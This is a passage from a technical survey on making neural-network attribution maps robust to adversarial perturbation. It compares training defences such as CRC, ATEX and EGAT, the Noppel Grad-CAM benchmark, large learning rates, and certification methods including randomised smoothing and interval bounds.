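If the loss is nearly linear over the permitted perturbations, the two objectives do not differ. Under an L-infinity limit of ε, the worst perturbation moves every feature by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Every score is then positive or zero, and both versions of the penalty equal ε × Σ_i |∂L/∂x_i|. Chen and colleagues likewise report that, in one-layer networks, their objectives reduce to soft-margin training, a classic method that penalises examples for lying too close to the decision boundary, even on the correct side.

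*Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) connects a different attribution penalty to adversarial training in a similar way. It also points out that changing the training instead of the attribution method lets integrated gradients keep all its axioms.

The penalty of Chen and colleagues can still miss a complete change in the map a reader sees, because it measures how strongly the loss responds to each feature, which does not always match how much the map changes. Suppose the input to the lender's model max(x₁, x₂) moves from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00), and treat the model's output as the loss for simplicity. The scores for this move are (−0.005, 0.005), so the penalty is 0.01. The model (x₁ + x₂)/2 has the same scores and penalty. But with a baseline of zeros, the integrated gradients of the first model flip completely, as before, while those of the second only change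 from (0.500, 0.495) to (0.495, 0.500).

A more direct method is to penalise the distance between the maps of x and x′. Ivankay and colleagues did this in a general framework that searches for the perturbation that changes the map most. One version also optimises the perturbation to change the prediction, as a dual attacker would.

Boopathy and colleagues (2020) used stable attribution maps to protect predictions. If the scores in a class's map add up to that class's logit, the logit can't change by more than the sum of the absolute changes in the scores. If the correct class's logit is 3 higher than another class's, an attacker must change the two maps by at least 3 in total to reverse their order. Boopathy and colleagues therefore penalise changes in both maps.

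Singh and colleagues (2020) instead train the gradient to resemble the image. A small perturbation hardly changes the image, so an attribution map that closely follows the image can't change much either. However, such a map may trace the outline of an object whether or not the network relies on that outline.

### Penalising curvature

Since curvature limits how far the gradient can turn, one can penalise curvature without searching for an attack. In later work from 2022, Dombrowski and colleagues penalise the size of the input Hessian H. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, this matrix has about 23 billion entries, but one can estimate its size without computing them all. If v is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers, then

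E[‖Hv‖²] = the sum of the squared entries of H

and software can compute Hv with roughly the effort of two gradients. In the softplus version of the lender's model with β = 100, the square root of this sum is 50 where the two ratings are equal. Lowering it makes the switch from one rating to the other more gradual.

Dombrowski and colleagues also use weight decay, which penalises large weights. Their bound on the Hessian of a softplus network contains a product of weight norms, so smaller weights lower the bound. Weight decay adds almost no computation, but lowering the bound may still leave the curvature high at a particular input.

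Wang and colleagues penalise only the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which corresponds to the direction in which the gradient changes fastest. For the loss of a ReLU network, the Hessian away from the kinks is

H = Jᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) J

where the rows of J are the input gradients of the logits and p holds the class probabilities. The largest eigenvalue is then cheap to find, because the matrix in the middle has only as many rows as there are classes.

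However, this formula contains no information about the kinks that flip the lender's attribution. With two classes, H simplifies to p₁p₂ × ggᵀ, where g is the difference between the two logit gradients. The only non-zero eigenvalue of H is p₁p₂‖g‖², and its eigenvector is g. A step along g changes the loss gradient's length but not its direction. In this case, the penalty can reduce the absolute size of sudden changes in the gradient, but it doesn't directly stop the gradient from changing direction.

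### Penalising changes in direction

Joo and colleagues (2023) observed that shrinking a model's gradients can be enough to reduce a penalty on the Hessian or L2 distance. If the lender divides every output by 10, the flip from (1, 0) to (0, 1) becomes a flip from (0.1, 0) to (0, 0.1). The L2 change falls from 1.41 to 0.14, but the two heatmaps look the same as before once they are on a common scale.

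Their cosine robust criterion, CRC, therefore also penalises the angle between the gradients g(x) and g(x + δ) of the predicted class. In simplified form, the loss is

(1 − λ₁ − λ₂) L + λ₁ (1 − cos(g(x), g(x + δ))) + λ₂ ‖g(x) − g(x + δ)‖

Choosing the perturbation δ at random avoids a many-step search, but the penalty then averages over noise. It would therefore usually miss a rare flip like the one near (1, 1.01) in the lender's model.

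Tang and colleagues (2022) avoid second derivatives in ATEX (adversarial training on explanations). They move each example a short way along its gradient, then a short way at right angles to it, and penalise any change in the output caused by the second move. The output is then nearly flat in every direction that is irrelevant under the original attribution.

ATEX can change the model's decisions as well as its attributions. At (1.00, 0.99), the gradient is (1, 0), so the second move changes only the neighbourhood rating. Raising that rating to 1.09 should raise the output to 1.09, but ATEX trains the model to keep the output at 1.00. The explanation becomes stable because this improvement in the rating no longer raises the output.

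### Nine defences tested on Grad-CAM

The papers that introduced these methods tested them mostly against prediction-preserving attacks on integrated gradients or the plain gradient. In 2026, Noppel and colleagues compared nine training methods under the same conditions. They trained three ResNet20 networks on CIFAR-10, defended copies of them with each method, and attacked the copies' Grad-CAM maps.

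Three of the methods are forms of ordinary adversarial training, which ignores attributions:

- PGD-AT trains on the perturbed image that projected gradient descent finds.
- TRADES trains on the clean image and adds a penalty if the class probabilities change under a perturbation.
- MART gives this penalty more weight when the network is unsure of the correct class.

Noppel and colleagues extended all three by penalising changes in the map and, for most attack types, searching for perturbations that target the map. The extended methods are called X-PGD-AT, X-TRADES and X-MART. X-PGD-AT is the same as one version of Ivankay's framework, applied to Grad-CAM. The comparison also included CRC, ATEX and RAR. RAR adapts the objective of Chen and colleagues to penalise the distance between two Grad-CAM maps.

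RAR compares maps only within the network being trained, so a constant map would incur no penalty. The X-methods also compare the maps with those of the original network. For the same reason, Noppel and colleagues measured how much each defence changed the maps of clean images, which earlier evaluations had largely left out.

The attacker knew the defended network and could change each colour value by up to 8/255. The attacks included ordinary adversarial examples, explanation-preserving attacks, prediction-preserving attacks and dual attacks. The prediction-preserving and dual attacks each had a targeted version, which made the attribution map show a square, and an untargeted version, which changed the map as much as possible.

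Each attack ran for 500 steps, with settings tuned separately for each defended network. The long search was needed because, although predictions changed quickly, the attack on the maps kept improving for at least 200 steps. Noppel and colleagues also found that maximising the classification error overwhelmed the part of the attack aimed at the map, so for attacks on the prediction they targeted the most probable wrong class instead.

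Noppel and colleagues used an error threshold to decide when a map counted as a square. They chose the threshold that best matched seven people's judgements of a sample of maps. The table gives results for the attack that preserves the prediction. The change in clean maps is the mean squared difference from the original network's maps.

| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Attacks that produced the square | Change in clean maps | Seconds per epoch |
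|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.9% | 99.8% | 0 | – |
| PGD-AT | 76.1% | 0.3% | 0.044 | 91 |
| TRADES | 79.8% | 0.3% | 0.036 | 96 |
| MART | 74.6% | 0.1% | 0.047 | 95 |
| X-PGD-AT | 71.0% | 99.9% | 0.099 | 607 |
| X-TRADES | 88.1% | 0.2% | 0.045 | 589 |
| X-MART | 83.5% | 69.2% | 0.095 | 606 |
| RAR | 87.1% | 98.3% | 0.093 | 612 |
| ATEX | 87.8% | 30.8% | 0.050 | 757 |
| CRC | 77.2% | 38.4% | 0.108 | 120 |

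Ordinary adversarial training almost completely stopped the attack, although it did not use attributions. It also worked when the attacker just wanted a different attribution map. The mean squared change in the map fell from 0.329 without a defence to about 0.02 with PGD-AT, TRADES or MART, while X-PGD-AT and RAR left it at about 0.3.

X-PGD-AT and RAR failed against the attack they had trained on. When Noppel and colleagues trained them on attacks that only change the prediction, the attacker never produced the square. One plausible reason is that a prediction-preserving attack keeps the image easy to classify, so training on it does little to make the network resist difficult perturbations. Poor settings may also have contributed to the failures, since the search tried only 30 combinations for each of these methods, initially training each combination for three epochs.

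The results for dual attacks were closer. Every form of adversarial training reduced the success rate of the square to 0.5% or less. Networks trained with PGD-AT, TRADES or MART classified 32% to 38% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 26% to 30% for the X-methods and RAR, 4% for ATEX and 1% for CRC.

Attacks that change the prediction but preserve the attribution map remained a problem. They reduced the accuracy of PGD-AT from 76% to 35%, which is still much better than the 0% of the undefended networks. The maps barely changed, so they do not show when such an attack has succeeded.

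Noppel and colleagues conclude that targeting attributions during training currently brings little or no benefit. X-TRADES is an exception for an owner who worries only about prediction-preserving attacks. It gave the same protection against the square as ordinary adversarial training, but lost 4 percentage points of accuracy instead of 12 to 17. However, this version of X-TRADES left predictions almost unprotected, with an accuracy of 3% under a dual attack.

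The explanation-aware methods took about six times as long per epoch as ordinary adversarial training. The difference between whole training runs could be much larger. ATEX ran for 200 epochs, which takes about 42 hours at the measured speed, while PGD-AT ran for ten, which takes about 15 minutes. Repeating the whole study would take about 16,320 hours on NVIDIA A100 graphics cards.

A defender doesn't seem to need to guess which false map an attacker will choose. Networks trained against maps highlighting the left half of the image also resisted maps highlighting the right half, and vice versa.

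Noppel and colleagues do not explain why ordinary adversarial training works so well. The derivation above suggests part of an answer, since both kinds of training limit how strongly the loss responds to each feature, but it concerns integrated gradients of the loss, not Grad-CAM. The benchmark also covers only one small architecture and one set of tiny images, and Grad-CAM may be easier to stabilise than the plain gradient because it averages derivatives over many positions. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, Mehrpanah and colleagues found that adversarial training of a ResNet-18 cut Grad-CAM's sensitivity from 0.27 to 0.07, but the plain gradient's only from 0.35 to 0.18.

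### Adversarial training with a guide map

A stable map can still point to the wrong part of an image. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, therefore combine adversarial training with a penalty that pulls the Grad-CAM map towards a guide map. Their method, EGAT, minimises

L + 0.5 × L_adv + L_guide + L_mix

The term L_adv penalises changes in the class probabilities and the map under a perturbation. L_guide is the distance from the guide map. L_mix applies similar requirements to blends of two images from the same class.

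Earlier methods often required people to mark the relevant regions by hand. EGAT avoids this by using a grey version of the image as the guide, on the grounds that brightness and contrast often reveal objects. This is a crude substitute because, in an image of a black dog in snow, the guide map is brightest in the snow, so the penalty pulls the attribution away from the dog.

On LabelMe, one of eight photograph collections in the tests, EGAT classified 55.7% of attacked images correctly, while none of the seven other methods exceeded 7.3%. Its accuracy on clean images was about as high as theirs, and training took 16% longer. However, the main comparison omits PGD-AT and TRADES. EGAT's classification loss and its penalty on changed probabilities together have the same form as TRADES, so these two terms alone might account for much of the gain. Chen, Chen and colleagues report, though, that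 removing any of the terms made either the predictions less robust or the explanations worse.

They also prove a bound on how much the output f can change when only the background of an image changes by a distance d:

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ‖∇f(x)‖ × d + (κ/2) × d²

Here the gradient is taken over the background features, and κ limits how fast it changes. The bound supports penalising unstable gradients. But EGAT penalises changes in Grad-CAM, which uses derivatives at an inner layer, and the proof doesn't show that this penalty lowers κ.

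EGAT's perturbations target only the prediction, and the main results measure accuracy and explanation quality without attacking the attribution map. These results are good evidence of more robust predictions, but they don't show whether an attacker could still change EGAT's attributions.

### A large learning rate instead of a penalty

All the methods described so far add something to training, but Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, can produce stable attributions by itself if its learning rate, which scales each weight update, is large enough.

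A single weight w with the loss (a/2)w² shows why the learning rate matters. The derivative is aw, so each update with learning rate η gives

w → w − ηaw = (1 − ηa)w

The weight approaches the minimum at 0 only if the curvature a is below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Training can settle in minima with curvature below 400 when η = 0.005, but only below 4 when η = 0.5. Large learning rates therefore rule out sharp minima. Researchers call the region just before training diverges the edge of stability.

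This is curvature with respect to the weights, while attribution robustness depends on the input. In a single layer z = w·x, the two are closely related because the derivative with respect to w is x and the derivative with respect to x is w:

‖∂z/∂w‖² = c × ‖∂z/∂x‖², where c = ‖x‖² / ‖w‖²

For deeper networks, an earlier theorem gives a similar inequality, where c is a sum of terms over all layers. If T is the average squared size of the derivatives with respect to the weights, then the average squared size of the input gradient is at most T/c. Near a stable minimum, T is at most 2/η, where η is the learning rate, so the bound becomes 2/(cη). If c stays the same, a learning rate 100 times as large makes this bound 100 times smaller.

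From this, Mehrpanah and colleagues derive the proposition that the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian is, on average, no higher after training with the larger of two learning rates. They assume that:

- training is close to convergence and stable
- the loss has continuous second derivatives in the weights and inputs
- c doesn't fall as the learning rate rises

Their derivation uses the squared loss, and they expect classification losses to behave similarly. In a three-layer network on MNIST, c did rise with the learning rate, and the attributions became more stable well before training converged.

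The proof has a gap, because a smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller value. If the upper bounds are 10 and 2, the actual values could be 1 and 1.5. Mehrpanah and colleagues state that the value gets closer to its upper bound as the learning rate grows, but this brings it closer to the smaller bound and so doesn't fix the proof.

The theory also replaces the Hessian with the part that depends only on first derivatives. For the squared loss, the largest eigenvalue of this part is the squared norm of the input gradient. The theory therefore explains why gradients should get smaller, but not why their direction should change more slowly as the input changes. The case for more stable attributions depends mainly on the experiments.

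### Results on Imagenette

In the Imagenette experiments, Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped each training run at a chosen training loss. For ResNet-50, the ordinary learning rate was 0.005 and the large one was 0.5. The vision transformer became unstable with a single large rate, so they raised the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.1 in most of the network but only to 0.01 in the final classifier. They measured sensitivity as the change in the plain gradient's direction under attack, averaged over 500 images; lower values are better.

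| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning rate | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 |
| Smooth activation during training | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
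| Smooth activation after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |

Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a model under the small change to its weights that most increases the loss, much as adversarial training uses the small change to the input that does so. ResNet-50 used softplus as its smooth activation, and the transformer used GELU.

The large learning rate reduced the typical rotation of ResNet-50's gradient from about 35 degrees to 6 and improved accuracy. The explicit penalty did about equally well, but training took roughly four times as long. Switching a trained ResNet-50 to softplus made its attributions perfectly stable but left it with 10% accuracy, no better than guessing among ten classes, so stability scores need to be read alongside accuracy.

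The gain was much smaller for the transformer because its attributions were already fairly stable. With its usual GELU activation instead of ReLUs, it also reached 0.07 at the ordinary learning rate. The large learning rate may therefore improve a typical transformer's accuracy without making its attributions more stable.

The results varied widely between images. Even with the large learning rate, ResNet-50's sensitivity had a standard deviation of 0.24, more than twice its mean of 0.10. Some attributions must still have changed a lot, and an attacker may be free to choose those images.

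On CIFAR-10, the large learning rate lowered ResNet-18's sensitivity from 0.35 to 0.24 for plain gradients, but raised it from 0.11 to 0.14 for integrated gradients. The sensitivity of a small transformer on STL-10, a dataset with few labelled images, fell only slightly, from 0.69 to 0.65. Imagenette has only about 13,000 images. Mehrpanah and colleagues leave tests on the full ImageNet and on pretrained transformers to future work.

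Besides relying on the softmax for second derivatives, the attack was weak because it took only ten steps of 0.01 within a permitted radius of 1. If the step size and radius refer to the same norm, it could use only a tenth of that radius. Random perturbations changed the gradient of the large-rate ResNet-50 by 0.15 on average, more than the 0.10 under attack, so the attack can't have found the worst case unless the random perturbations were larger. With the ordinary learning rate, random perturbations changed the gradient by 0.23 on average, which supports a real gain from the large rate, but a smaller one than the attack results suggested.

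Adversarial training wasn't tested fairly either, because its perturbations for ResNet-50 were limited to 0.0001, hundreds of times smaller than the 8/255 in Noppel's benchmark. That benchmark also shows that a customary training schedule with a high initial learning rate isn't enough. Its undefended networks started training at 0.1, twenty times the ordinary rate here, yet a 500-step attack forged nearly all their Grad-CAM maps. This doesn't refute the theory, because Noppel and colleagues later lowered the rate to 0.001 and used a different dataset.

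### Why the gain doesn't extend to attention weights

When attention weights serve as attributions, a large learning rate can make them less stable. Softmax makes the weights in each row of an attention layer sum to 1, and their entropy measures how evenly they are spread. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that raising the minimum entropy the layer can reach reduces the largest possible change in the weights.

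For example, suppose a layer spreads its attention evenly over four patches, with weights of 0.25 each. If an attacker can push the weights to (1, 0, 0, 0), they change by 0.87 in the L2 norm. If the layer can't concentrate its attention beyond (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), the same attacker can change them by only 0.17.

Larger learning rates led to larger weight matrices in the attention layers, which allow narrower attention. Larger learning rates therefore reduce the input curvature but give the attacker more room to move the attention weights. Keeping the attention nearly even would prevent this, but the resulting map would be nearly uniform and explain little.

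To test this account, Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced softmax with kernelised attention, which passes the layer's inputs through a simple function and doesn't make the weights add up to 1. The table shows the sensitivity of five kinds of attention map on Imagenette. Rollout and flow are two ways of tracing attention through all the layers.

| Attention map | Softmax, ordinary rate | Softmax, large rate | Kernelised, ordinary rate | Kernelised, large rate |
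|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Mean over layers | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Flow | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Attention combined with gradients | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 1.01 |

With softmax, the large rate improved none of the maps and roughly doubled or tripled the sensitivity of three. With kernelised attention, it improved three and made one worse. This reversal fits the theory, but it appeared only when the simple function was GELU, not ReLU, softplus or two other choices. Mehrpanah and colleagues don't yet know why.

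Kernelised attention isn't a practical defence in this form. Even with the large learning rate, four of the five maps were less stable than those of the softmax transformer with ordinary training. An owner would also have to train the new network from scratch, because it can't use weights from a pretrained softmax transformer.

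## Guarantees that an attribution cannot change much

Researchers have mostly judged defences by attacking them, but a defence that survives may only have faced a weak attack. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated size can change an attribution by more than a stated amount, so it does not depend on which attacks have been tried.

The certified radius is usually smaller than the true one. An attribution certified to a radius of 0.01 may be stable up to 0.5, and failing to certify an attribution doesn't show that an attack exists. A certificate also covers only an attribution computed in one particular way, and users don't always look at that map.

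### Regions where the gradient is constant

Every unit in a ReLU network is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the network is a linear function of its input and the gradient of each logit is constant. The inputs that share one on-off pattern form a linear region with flat sides. The distance from an input x to the nearest side is therefore a radius within which the plain gradient can't change.

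If z_j(x) is the input that unit j receives before its ReLU, the L2 radius is

r = min over j of |z_j(x)| / ‖∇z_j(x)‖

The lender's network for max(x₁, x₂) has three units, ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂). At (1.00, 0.99), the first unit switches at a distance of 0.01/√2, or about 0.007, and the other two at 0.99. The certified radius is about 0.007, which is exactly the distance at which the gradient flips.

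Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) calculate this radius for ReLU networks. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) contrasts their method with its own. Lee et al.'s method guarantees that the attribution stays identical within the radius, and it applies to the plain gradient that users already see. But a direct calculation needs the gradient of every hidden unit, and the radius tends to be tiny in a deep network because a single unit close to switching can limit it. VGG-16 has about 13.5 million ReLU units for one photograph. If the distances at which a million units switch were spread evenly and independently between 0 and 1, the smallest would average about one millionth. Real distances aren't independent, but adding units still can't increase the minimum.

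Many of these switches don't change the gradient. At (1, 0.005), the second and third units of the lender's network switch at a distance of 0.005, so the certified radius is 0.005. But their effects on the gradient cancel, and it stays at (1, 0) up to a distance of 0.70, where the two ratings become equal.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, originally a method for certifying predictions, avoids this problem by ignoring the network's structure. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy, and returns the most common class. If the input moves slightly, the noisy copies move with it, and their old and new distributions mostly overlap. The share of copies in each class therefore can't change suddenly, however erratic the classifier is.

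The same argument works for any function h with values between 0 and 1. Let h̄(x) be its average over noise with standard deviation σ, and suppose h̄(x) = p. After a perturbation δ with an L2 norm of at most ρ,

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ρ/σ) ≤ h̄(x + δ) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ρ/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For p = 0.9 and ρ = σ/2, for example, the average can't fall below 0.78. The worst case is a function that is 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other, with δ pointing straight across.

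SmoothGrad already averages over Gaussian noise, so Levine and colleagues apply the bound to each feature's score. Feature i is certain to keep a score at least as high as feature j if

Φ(Φ⁻¹(h̄_i) − 2ρ/σ) ≥ h̄_j

The condition has a factor of 2 because an attacker may lower one score while raising the other. In the lender's example with σ = 0.1, the scores are 0.53 and 0.47, and the condition holds up to ρ = 0.007. Smoothing therefore doesn't make income's first place any safer, but it does limit how much the scores can change. If an attacker moves the input by 0.0141, income's score can't drop below 0.47.

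### From single scores to top-k overlap

Levine and colleagues guarantee a minimum top-k overlap. If the i-th highest score is certain to stay above the (2k − i)-th highest, at least i of the top k features stay in the top k.

With k = 1,000 and i = 800, the comparison is between the 800th and 1,200th scores. Suppose that fewer than 800 of the original top 1,000 features stayed in the top 1,000. Then at least 201 features from below rank 1,000 would have entered it, and at least one of them would originally have ranked 1,201 or lower. But the 800 originally highest features all still score higher than that feature, so they must be in the top 1,000 too, which contradicts the assumption.

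Nobody can compute the averages exactly, so the certificate has to allow for sampling error. With q noisy copies, n features and a confidence of 95%, every estimated score is within

c = √(ln(2n / 0.05) / (2q))

of its true average. For a photograph with 150,528 numbers and the usual 50 copies, c is 0.395. Two scores would have to differ by at least 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes the guarantee useless. With 8,192 copies, c falls to 0.031.

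Even then, ordinary SmoothGrad, with each map scaled to a maximum of 1, had practically no guarantee. A few extreme gradients probably push nearly all the other scores towards 0, where the gaps between ranks are too small. Levine and colleagues therefore developed Sparsified SmoothGrad, which sets the highest-scored fraction τ of features in each noisy map to 1 and the rest to 0, then averages the maps. A feature's score is the share of noisy copies in which it ranked in the top fraction τ.

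This also gives a guarantee for single features. With τ = 10%, the scores add up to a tenth of the number of features, so at most 20% of features can have a score of 0.5 or more. A feature that ranks in the top 10% in at least half of the copies is therefore in the top 20% of the final map. If the perturbation is much smaller than the noise and there are enough copies, the feature is certain to stay there.

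Levine and colleagues computed certificates for 64 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50, using the top 20% of features. Sparsified SmoothGrad gave meaningful guarantees, but for an L2 radius of only 0.03. Spread evenly over a photograph's 150,528 pixel values, that is a change of 0.00008 per value. An attacker who has to save the result as an ordinary image with 256 brightness levels could change at most 58 values by one level each within that radius. The attacks in earlier sections could change every value, with a limit of 8 levels or more per value.

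On CIFAR-10, Levine and colleagues attacked a slightly relaxed version of their method with much larger perturbations. This version was clearly more robust than SmoothGrad, but no more robust than a variant that averages squared gradients, for which they could certify almost nothing. So a method without a useful certificate can still resist attacks well.

The theorem also does not quite match practice, because it compares the estimated map of one image with the exact average map of the other, while a user who computes both maps gets two estimates.

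### A certificate based on differential privacy

An L2 certificate converts badly to the L-infinity norm, because changing all n features by ε gives an L2 norm of ε√n. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy*, set out to certify top-k overlap under any norm. Differential privacy protects personal records by adding noise until changing one record hardly affects the distribution of the output. Liu and colleagues use the same idea to hide a small perturbation of an image. They measure the difference between the output distributions P and Q, before and after the perturbation, by the Rényi divergence

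D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) × ln E_Q[(P/Q)^α]

For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and a perturbation with L2 norm L, the Rényi divergence of order α is at most αL²/(2σ²). Rényi-Robust-Smooth replaces the scores in each noisy map with fixed values that depend only on rank, then averages the maps. If the divergence is small enough, the average map must keep a stated share of its top features.

For larger norms, they use a flatter noise distribution with sharper edges. They tested it on VOC2007 photographs with VGG-16 and 50 noisy copies. For L-infinity attacks of size 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, they report guaranteed overlaps of 0.67, 0.51 and 0.27 and measured overlaps of 0.67, 0.66 and 0.63.

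The proof doesn't support these L-infinity guarantees. The noise lemma covers a change to one input value, but an L-infinity attacker can change all of them, and the divergences add up because the noise on each value is independent. With the noise used in the experiments and an attack of size 0.03, the divergence is about 0.17 for one value and about 25,000 for a 224 by 224 colour image, which is far too large to guarantee any overlap. The measured overlaps don't support the guarantees either, because the attacks targeted the plain gradient instead of the smoothed map. The L2 guarantee doesn't have this problem, since the Gaussian bound depends only on the perturbation's L2 norm.

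### Certificates for single pixels

An overlap of 80% doesn't tell a doctor which highlighted pixels are reliable. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, therefore certify each pixel separately. They compute an attribution map for many noisy copies of an image and mark the top K% of pixels in each. If a pixel is in the top K% in more than a share τ of the copies, they certify it as important. If it is outside the top K% in more than a share τ, they certify it as unimportant. Otherwise they leave it undecided. The L2 radius is the same for all certified pixels:

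R = σ Φ⁻¹(τ)

With σ = 0.1 and τ = 0.75, R is 0.067. At (1.00, 0.99), income has the larger gradient in 53% of the copies, so both ratings stay undecided. At (1.10, 1.00), income has the larger gradient in 76% of the copies, so it counts as certified.

The argument proves that the majority stays on the same side within this radius, so a certified pixel can't switch directly from important to unimportant. The theorem in the paper states that the pixel keeps its label, which is slightly too strong. For example, if the applicant's ratings change to (1.08, 1.02), a move of only 0.028, income wins in 66% of the copies and becomes undecided.

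The method treats the attribution as a black box. Anani and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers, including a ResNet-152 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. LRP and RISE gave the best balance of certified pixels, correct location and faithfulness. RISE covers random parts of an image and records how the output changes. The resulting map has only three possible values per pixel, so it does not show how much one important pixel outweighs another.

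### Intervals for inputs and weights

Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, certify the plain gradient without adding noise. They replace each input feature with an interval, such as x_i − ε to x_i + ε, and calculate an interval for every unit, layer by layer. They then do the same in the backward pass, which gives a lower and an upper limit for each entry of the gradient. Every gradient an attacker can reach lies between these limits.

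At (1.00, 0.99) with ε = 0.004, the difference x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.002 and 0.018, so the first unit stays on and the gradient must be (1, 0). With ε = 0.006, the difference may be negative, and the bounds on each gradient entry widen to the interval from 0 to 1. Together, these intervals also allow the gradients (0, 0) and (1, 1), which never occur. In a deep network, this overestimate of the possible gradients grows from layer to layer.

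To rule out a forged map, Wicker and colleagues find the point within the limits that is closest to the attacker's target. If that point is still too far from the target, no attack can succeed. The whole calculation takes about as long as four predictions.

This is the only method in this section that also covers changes to the model. Each weight W can vary between W − γ|W| and W + γ|W|. If every weight in the lender's network can change by up to 2.5%, the gradient at (1.0, 0.2) stays between 0.95 and 1.05 for income and between −0.10 and 0.10 for the neighbourhood. This protects against small changes to a model, but hardly against a dishonest supplier, who has no reason to stop at 2.5%. A weight of zero must also stay at zero, so the limits exclude the retuned model f′ = x₁ + c(x₁ − x₂), which gives the neighbourhood a nonzero weight where f = x₁ gives it zero.

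Wicker and colleagues could certify almost none of the medical images on ordinarily trained networks, so they added the total width of the gradient's intervals to the training loss. They tested this method on two financial datasets, MNIST and three sets of small medical images. For the medical images, they certified attributions against pixel changes of up to 0.025 and weight changes of up to 2.5%. The training reduced accuracy by 3% on chest X-rays, 5% on skin images and 20% on blood cells. On blood cells, it raised the share of certified images from 0% to 73%.

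For untargeted attacks on MNIST, they used a lenient threshold, counting an attribution as robust if its relative change stayed below 2. The lender's attribution would count as robust under this threshold even though it flipped from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a relative change of 1.41.

The method handles networks with about half a million weights, but not VGG-16, where the intervals become too wide. It also doesn't cover pooling or batch normalisation layers.

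Training for robust predictions may also narrow the intervals. On the chest X-rays, certified training for predictions reduced the average width from 10.2 to 0.026, although smaller gradients may account for part of this. Training on the gradient itself narrowed the intervals about a hundred times further. Levine and colleagues found much less benefit from ordinary adversarial training on MNIST. Under an attack on the plain gradient, the adversarially trained network kept a top-k overlap of 58.5%, compared with 57.3% for an undefended one. Adversarial training did much better in Noppel's later benchmark, but that result was for Grad-CAM.

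### Bounds that rest on an approximation

Wang and Kong (2023), in *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations*, bound the attribution's change in an already trained model:

‖A(x + δ) − A(x)‖ ≤ ξ × ε

Here ε limits the L2 norm of δ, and ξ is the largest singular value of the matrix of derivatives of A at x, which measures how fast the attribution can change at x. For the plain gradient, this matrix is the input Hessian. The bound resembles the earlier one, curvature times distance, but uses only the curvature at x instead of the highest curvature between x and x + δ. It holds only if the attribution changes linearly throughout the permitted neighbourhood.

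The softplus version of the lender's network shows how much depends on this assumption. The attack moves the input from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00), a distance of 0.0141.

| β | Bound from the curvature at (1.00, 0.99) | Real change in the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1.41 |

At β = 1,000, the network is almost flat at the starting point and bends sharply just beyond it, so the bound is about a thousand times too small. The bound would be 0 for the plain gradient of a ReLU network, so Wang and Kong replace ReLU with softplus. The bound then applies to a smoothed copy of the network.

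They also consider only the runner-up class when requiring that the predicted class stay the same. The upper bound still holds, because ignoring a restriction on the attacker can't lower it.

They tested the bound for integrated gradients on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, using networks trained by six robust methods and L2 perturbations of 0.05 or 0.1. Depending on the network, up to 6.2% of the attacked attributions changed by more than the bound allows, even though they used a standard attack on predictions. On CIFAR-10, at most 0.42% did.

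To correct the bound, Wang and Kong multiply it by a factor that they measure by moving the input a distance ε in the most sensitive direction, but the sign of that direction is arbitrary. In the lender's example with β = 1,000, a step towards (1.01, 0.98) barely changes the attribution and leaves the bound at 0.001, while a step the opposite way flips the attribution. None of more than 10 million attacks broke the corrected L2 bound or a separate L-infinity bound, but for the L2 bound the evidence is again only that it survived known attacks.

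| Method | What it limits | Perturbation | Tested on | Computation for one input | Is it the map users see? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear region | Any change in the gradient | L2, 0.007 | Lender's example | One gradient per ReLU unit | Yes |
| Sparsified SmoothGrad | Top-k overlap | L2, 0.03 | ImageNet | 8,192 gradients | Only if it replaces the usual map |
| Rényi-Robust-Smooth | Top-k overlap | L-infinity, 0.02 to 0.04 (not proved) | VOC2007 | 50 gradients | Only if it replaces the usual map |
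| Pixel certificates | Switches between important and unimportant | L2, σΦ⁻¹(τ) | ImageNet | Many noisy maps | Only if it replaces the usual map |
| Intervals | Range of each gradient entry | L-infinity, 0.025, or weights by 2.5% | Small medical images | About four predictions | Yes, for a specially trained network |
| Singular-value bound | L2 or cosine distance | L2, 0.05 to 0.1 | MNIST, Fashion MNIST, CIFAR-10 | Largest singular value of a derivative matrix | Nearly (softplus copy) |

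### Predictions that survive added features

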